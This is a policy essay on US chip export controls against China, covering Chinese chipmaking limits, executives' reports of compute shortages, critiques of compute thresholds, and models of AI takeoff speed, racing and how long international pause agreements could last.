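In his January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei replied to the claim about DeepSeek by arguing that its V3 model was close to American models seven to ten months older. He argued that its low cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, in which the cost of a given level of ability fell about 4x a year. The $6 million also covered only a single training run. He cited reports, which he couldn't confirm, that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. On this account, DeepSeek's success shows that a follower can do well with a moderate number of chips, but it doesn't show that more chips wouldn't help.

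Scarcity helps Chinese developers catch up only if it leads them to efficiency improvements that their rivals can't or don't use. If a method makes training twice as efficient and both countries adopt it, the ratio of their effective compute stays the same. DeepSeek has published its models, so American developers can study them. Nobody knows how many of their improvements Chinese developers would have made without the controls.

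### Chips made in China

The evidence is better for the second effect, a stronger domestic chip industry. Huawei's share of China's AI processor market roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. The Hindustan Times also cites a UBS forecast that Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which Chinese companies expected to raise local products' share of their AI chip budgets from 30% to 46% within a year. Beijing plans to spend 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion) on data centres over five years, with at least 80% of the technology coming from local suppliers.

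CEPA, a Washington think-tank, cites an estimate that Huawei could meet half of China's demand for compute by 2028. It adds that a state-backed company has started making advanced deep ultraviolet lithography equipment, which is less capable than ASML's best machines. If Chinese factories could buy enough of this equipment at home, they would escape one of the tightest controls.

But market share is a poor measure of compute. If four of every ten chips sold in China were made there, ending imports would raise the domestic share from 40% to 100% without adding any chips. The UBS forecast also covers only new supply, while companies keep using chips they bought earlier. This helps reconcile it with IFP's forecast, in which American-designed chips still provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027.

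Chinese factories are having trouble making more chips. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, and DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. SMIC is also stuck at 7-nanometre technology because it can't buy the equipment for more advanced processes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The shortage of memory is worse. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun to make HBM3, a kind of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Huawei put Chinese-made memory in about 16% of its 2026 AI chips. For the rest, it used stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes.

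Huawei's output remains small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations made deliberately generous assumptions, with Huawei's production rising from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027. It still found that Huawei's compute output would fall from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia would be increasing both the number and the quality of its chips faster.

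Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system rivals a leading Nvidia system on some measures, but it costs about $8 million and uses more chips, which are in short supply. Huawei has also brought forward the release of a new training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. The earlier release helps only to the extent that SMIC can make the chips and memory makers can supply the memory.

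Restricting chips raises demand for Chinese ones, which could backfire by strengthening China's chip industry. Controls on chipmaking equipment reduce that risk by limiting how many chips Chinese factories can make. Even with both controls, China's industry may eventually catch up, so the backfire argument has more force over ten years than over two.

### Beijing's refusal of the H200

China's government has itself blocked chips that the United States would allow. Beijing withheld approval to import about 600,000 Nvidia H200s from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by The Straits Times. Since an H200 has about as much computing power as an H100, those chips could replace roughly half of the compute that Chinese firms rent in large overseas clusters.

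Beijing's refusal of American chips makes the delay from American controls harder to measure, because part of China's shortage is Beijing's own choice, which it can reverse if the shortage becomes too harmful. The refusal also weakens one argument for looser controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that selling to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Beijing seems to have recognised this danger and decided to avoid it, so looser sales rules might not have preserved that dependence.

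The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that leaving rented cloud access unregulated lets the US government see more of what Chinese companies are doing, preserves American suppliers' market share, and allows Washington to threaten to withdraw access later. The November rule uses up some of that leverage. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes a Shanghai venture capitalist who says the restrictions have made everyone more determined to switch to Chinese hardware.

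Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. Chinese developers have generally preferred Nvidia chips for the most demanding training and used domestic chips to run finished models. If V5 is competitive and DeepSeek trained it mainly on Huawei chips, the quality of domestic chips will look like less of an obstacle, but their limited supply will remain one.

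### What Chinese executives say about shortages

Chinese developers' own statements are the best evidence that compute matters to them. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told investors in November 2026 that a future Hunyuan model could take longer to develop if access to compute were reduced, and added, "It sets everyone back in China." Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years.

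The effect on Moonshot could be much larger, because it depends heavily on overseas data centres. Its major releases have come about six months apart, and a person familiar with its operations said the company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. The person thought the next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around the middle of 2027. The usual schedule would put it in January, so the rule would delay it by five or six months.

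Chip restrictions affect Chinese companies very differently, which a national average doesn't show. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they have other businesses that can pay for more. Smaller developers such as Moonshot and MiniMax aren't profitable and may need to rent chips from these rivals. If the large companies take up the available domestic compute, the best Chinese model may arrive with little delay even if several developers fall far behind or stop competing.

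This evidence warrants some caution. Tencent and Alibaba have an interest in blaming disappointing progress on outside causes when they talk to investors, and the accounts about Moonshot and Z.ai come from unnamed people. Still, the complaints began long before the November rule, and running models creates chip shortages even for developers that can train them with little compute.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 to excellent reviews, then had to acknowledge complaints that it was extremely slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Distillation doesn't solve the chip shortage, because a copied model still needs chips every time someone uses it. Moonshot and DeepSeek partly avoid the shortage by publishing their models, so that companies with more chips can run them for customers elsewhere. But the developers then give up much of the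 revenue that could have paid for their next training run.

### Hooker's case against compute as a proxy

A different objection is that compute was never a reliable measure of capability. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so governments that rely on compute overestimate how well they can predict a model's capabilities.

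Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, beat Falcon 180B, an older model with more than 20 times as many parameters. Better data, more training after pre-training, and more computation when the model is in use can all raise performance without a larger pre-training run, so a rule that counts only pre-training FLOP will miss these improvements.

The comparison understates how much compute mattered. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text), whereas Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion. Multiplying parameters by tokens shows that Falcon used only about five times as much training compute. At the slower published rates, two years of algorithmic progress would more than make up that difference, but the models were less than a year apart. So the example is evidence that methods improved rapidly, but it doesn't show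 that a developer using the newer methods would gain nothing from five times the compute.

Hooker's criticism also applies more directly to fixed thresholds for individual models, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP, than to limits on a country's chips. Generating training data, training on practice problems, using more compute per answer and serving customers all use the same supply of chips, so limiting that supply affects all of them, even though a pre-training threshold would miss most.

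Her argument is strongest against the assumption that a compute ratio translates directly into a lead. A 16-fold advantage has coincided with a gap of six or seven months, and better distillation or a new training method could change that gap even if the number of chips stayed the same. Months of compute delay are therefore a reasonable measure of how a rule affects large-scale training and use, but a government can't use them to predict when a particular dangerous ability will reach another country.

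## What takeoff speed implies for chip controls

A lead of a given number of months is worth more when AI is improving faster. To express it as progress at the earlier pace, multiply the months by the speed-up:

value of lead = months of lead × (current pace / earlier pace)

If progress runs ten times faster than before, a six-month lag equals five years of progress at the earlier pace, which is the time between GPT-3 and GPT-5. At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, the same lag equals just under a year of progress.

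The calculation assumes the leader has moved at the higher pace for the whole six months. During a takeoff the pace is still rising, so the gap is smaller at first. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all AI research, the pace could rise tenfold in about 17 months if no other bottleneck appeared. On their figures, when the leader reached the tenfold pace, a rival six months behind on the same path would trail by about two years of progress at the old pace.

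The 17-month estimate assumes a generous λ of 1.4, at which doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. With the same returns to research effort but a λ of 0.5, the tenfold speed-up would take almost four years. It would also require software to become about 16 million times as efficient, instead of a few hundred times, and a gain that large may not be physically possible.

What a government should restrict, and when, depends on what drives the takeoff:

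| Takeoff | What to restrict first | When controls matter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, driven by more compute | Chipmaking equipment and yearly chip supply | Throughout, for many years | The rival has time to build its own industry |
| Fast, driven by software | Chips the rival could use when takeoff starts | Before takeoff | Later restrictions have little time to work |
| Limited by experiments | Every chip that can run useful experiments | Throughout | Enforcement has to cover many more chips |

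These are inferences from the forecasts, not reasons that officials have given for their controls.

### When progress comes from more chips

If each advance needs much more compute, takeoff lasts for years, and the chips a country owns today soon matter much less. If its stock doubles every year, today's chips make up only an eighth of the total after three years, or less once some wear out. Blocking one large shipment therefore has little lasting effect, while a permanent cut in yearly supply puts the country further behind every year.

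A rival that can't import chips will try to make them, and a slow takeoff gives it time to succeed. That makes chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory the most important things to control. The takeoff argument for controls is weakest when takeoff is slow, because a six-month lead then amounts to only about six months of progress. The military and commercial arguments still apply, but the country imposing the controls has to keep its allies' cooperation for perhaps a decade.

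### When progress comes from software

In a fast takeoff, the size of the AI workforce depends on inference compute. Chan and colleagues estimate that size by dividing the number of tokens a developer can generate in a day by the number a model uses to do one researcher's daily work. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and models used about 500,000 on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. That gives 20 million AI researchers, to within about a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands of human researchers that frontier companies employ.

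The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. It also counts all of OpenAI's inference compute, so the company would have to stop serving customers to run a workforce that large. But even a tenth as many AI workers would be an enormous workforce.

By the same arithmetic, a country with a sixteenth of that compute could still run more than a million AI researchers. Chip controls can't keep such a rival from automating its research, but they can slow that research down. Suppose research output is proportional to compute^λ, with λ = 0.5. A country with five times its rival's compute would then do research about 2.2 times (√5) as fast, and one with 16 times the compute would do it four times as fast. Taking away a third of a rival's chips would slow its research by only 18%.

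Chan and colleagues expect that at full automation, even the present rate of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce 100-fold over months or years without any new chips. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so chips ordered after such a takeoff began might arrive after it was over. In that case, only controls already in force while both countries were building up their stocks of chips would matter.

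How fast takeoff must be before later controls become useless can be worked out from a model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. It covers the period from the Automated Coder, AI that does all of a developer's programming, to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Its central equation is:

pace of progress = research productivity of current AI × (research compute)^0.5

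Productivity rises tenfold over the period and compute doubles every six months. At full speed the leader takes 18 months, a figure Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project. The table also applies the equation to two other durations. It adds a follower that starts at the same level with a fifth of the leader's compute and learns nothing from the leader.

| Leader's takeoff | Follower's takeoff if its compute keeps doubling | Follower's takeoff if it gets no new chips |
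|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 18 months | 28 months | 71 months |
| 36 months | 49 months | 271 months |

In a three-month takeoff, cutting off the follower's chip supply on the first day delays it by about a month. The gap in chips already installed matters much more, since it doubles the time the follower needs. In an 18-month takeoff, the same cutoff adds three and a half years, so controls introduced at the start would be quite useful. The last figure in the table is about 23 years, and no large country would go that long without making its own chips. Equipment controls matter most in that case.

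Governments would also have to act faster than usual. The US remote-access rule gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence. If AI progress were ten times faster, those 90 days would bring as much progress as two and a half years did at the earlier pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates the problem by speeding up the twentieth century tenfold. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Officials who review chip exports case by case would face similar pressure, though they might have AI to help them.

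A government can still restrict a rival's use of chips after they are installed if the rival is renting them. The United States can't recall a chip from a data centre in China, but it can press a data centre in Malaysia to disconnect a Chinese customer. A government that expects a fast takeoff therefore has more reason to worry about selling chips to a rival than about renting them out, provided it is sure it could cut off access in time.

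### When experiments are the bottleneck

If AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments, the pace of research depends on the compute available to run them. In the strictest case, research output is proportional to compute (λ = 1). A country that loses a third of its chips then does research a third more slowly, and a country with five times the compute does it five times as fast. Because better software doesn't set off a self-sustaining acceleration, there is no date after which new restrictions come too late.

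Chips that serve customers matter too, since a developer can switch them to experiments. The value of small clusters depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. China's scattered small data centres contribute little if researchers must test ideas at close to the size of their largest models. If researchers can extrapolate from small tests, even the graphics cards that fall just below US limits are useful, though compute would then constrain research less. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed but note that extrapolation from very small experiments already works in some cases.

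If compute is a tight bottleneck on AI progress, each confiscated or undelivered chip slows a rival more, but the bottleneck also prevents explosive progress. Chip controls would therefore slow a rival most when each month of lead is worth relatively little.

### Whether a rival could steal the lead

A rival that steals a model's weights gains all the ability built into them at once. If progress had been running at ten times the earlier pace, one theft could close a gap worth five years. The rival would still need chips to run the model. With a sixteenth of the leader's compute and λ at 0.5, it would continue from the same level at a quarter of the leader's pace, and the leader would pull ahead again unless the thefts continued. Chip controls therefore protect the leader's advantage in the pace of research but not the results, which security has to protect.

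*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. The follower advances through its own research and by gradually absorbing the leader's methods. Halving the growth of its research capacity, a stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time. Halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's methods adds 2.9 months.

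This doesn't show that security is twice as valuable, because halving a growth rate and halving a rate of absorption aren't equally hard, and Gan doesn't model their costs. In a simpler version of the model with constant speeds, a 10% cut in the follower's own research and a 10% cut in absorption each add about 0.6 months. The result also depends on absorbed methods supplying 81% of the follower's early progress, a figure that Gan inferred from the assumed lead and catch-up time rather than measured.

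### Races and pre-emptive attacks

Ord points out that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. This prospect makes a lead valuable but also dangerous, because a government that expects to fall permanently behind might abandon safety precautions to keep up, or attack before the leader becomes too strong. Chan and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warn that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals might take or threaten pre-emptive action to stop it.

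Defenders of controls can reply that the prize would tempt China to race anyway, and that a country with fewer chips gets less out of racing. China's push to make its own chips shows that controls can provoke an industrial response, but not that they have made its developers less careful. This is a good reply to the concern about racing, but it does little to answer the concern about pre-emption, because a government can sabotage a data centre without having many AI chips of its own, and may be more willing to if it has no hope of catching up.

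To reduce that risk, Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share information about AI incidents, agree to report early signs of an acceleration, and make clear whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated AI research. They also recommend war games. These measures would help more if governments arranged them before a fast takeoff, for the same reason chip controls would.

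### Whether anyone would spend the lead on caution

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the time to slow down and do safety research. American developers compete with one another, and they could use up a lead over China without slowing down. In Gan's model, the takeoff period lasts 18 months when three developers race, and 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interests. If only one developer slows down, the others slow only part of the way. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

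The usual answer is that a lead at least makes caution possible, since few governments would slow their own companies with a rival close behind. In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan treats the lead as a limited amount of time that the leader can use for delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the leader could delay for about a year before losing its lead.

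That year of delay is more useful if compute is growing. If compute doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving more for safety research. In one version of this policy, the estimated chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure, and the protection from safety research is also a guess because nobody has measured it, so the estimated reduction is only as reliable as those two guesses.

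A leading country can raise the risk of catastrophe by using up its lead at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for slowing down late in takeoff, when AI is most dangerous and also most useful for safety research. It favours a limit on each company's monthly risk, set by outside assessors. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that such a limit reduces the risk from the leader's own AI, but raises the chance of catastrophe worldwide from 80% to 97% if the rival keeps racing. The rival catches up just as both countries' AI reaches its most dangerous stage. With a constant limit on research compute and more safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 41%.

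The disagreement depends on how far behind the rival is and whether it slows down. The AI Futures Project's reasoning holds if China slows down too or is too far behind to matter. In Gan's model, the follower never slows down and does safety research at half the leader's rate. The AI Futures Project does accept that weak protection against theft is a reason to spend more time at lower levels of ability.

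### Limiting compute to slow AI everywhere

Governments could also use their control over chips to limit their own developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the FLOP used in training and verify the cap by tracking chips and checking how they are used. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, so that better algorithms wouldn't make the cap ineffective. Existing AI services would continue.

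The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, sets out a longer process called Plan A. The two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and start again in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without their intervention. The project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In their summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox add that countries would use tradable compute permits to hold growth to one doubling a year.

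Another summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, reports a claim that about 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up. The 99% figure may be roughly right for the world but not for China. ChinaTalk's figures imply that about 40% of the compute available to Chinese firms is in clusters of 2,000 chips or fewer. That is only about 2% of the combined American and Chinese total, but inspectors would have to find many small sites.

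The plan also includes measures meant to keep either country from gaining by cheating. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or each could build its data centres in third countries, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war. These arrangements require much more trust, or more fear of superintelligence, than chip controls do.

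A government could start by restricting its own country's AI developers. The AI Futures Project suggests a temporary pause, or requiring developers to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. It also suggests letting them do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. IFP prefers that developers move resources to applications or safety research only after automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, but accepts that new evidence might make the case against restraint stronger than the case for it.

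Denying chips to a rival can conflict with limiting everyone's compute. Export controls encourage China to build an independent supply chain, which American companies would be unable to help monitor. They also give Beijing a reason to see a proposed limit as another attempt to hold China back. But a country short of chips may gain more from an agreement that limits its rival's compute too.

### How long an agreement could last

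Gan asks how long two rival countries would keep a promise to pause. His main example uses the same assumptions as above, with compute doubling every six months, an 18-month takeoff, and a follower six months behind. Each country is tempted to resume research in secret, and each pays for monitoring to catch the other. The agreement holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

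The gap in ability stays fixed during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that cheats later catches up faster. It needs 12 months to reach the leader's level if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two years. With less time to respond, more monitoring is needed, and it becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause.

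| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never holds |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race, instead of 50% | 10.8 |

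The last two results imply that chip controls can both help and hurt an agreement. They help by keeping the follower short of compute, which gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. But if they also make the leader more likely to win a race, the follower gains less by cooperating, and the agreement ends sooner.

These models are calibrated thought experiments. Gan describes their numbers as a scenario, not estimates, and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. The 18.9-month figure is especially sensitive to the assumed risks. When he replaces the risks in the game with the much higher ones from his own takeoff model, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Even when it holds, the minimum monitoring has only a 32% chance of catching a cheating follower in time. The calculated benefit of a pause also depends on whether the first country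 to finish takeoff can end the danger from the other. If it can, a two-year mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%, but if it can't, the chance is still 79%.

The direction of the main result is more believable than its date. If a pause stops research while computing power keeps growing, takeoff is faster when research resumes. In Gan's example, a leader that restarts after three years completes the whole takeoff period in 3.6 months instead of 18. Plan A's limit on growth would ease this problem by slowing the build-up of chips.

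Plan A would still be harder to enforce than the example suggests. Countries in Gan's example pause at the Automated Coder, whereas Plan A pauses at AI that matches top experts. In his model, the same compute produces research ten times as fast at that level as at the Automated Coder level. *AI breakout time* argues more generally that countries that pause at a higher level have less time to catch a cheat before it reaches dangerous capabilities. A pause at a lower level would be easier to police, but countries would have to agree to it sooner and give up more of AI's potential benefits.
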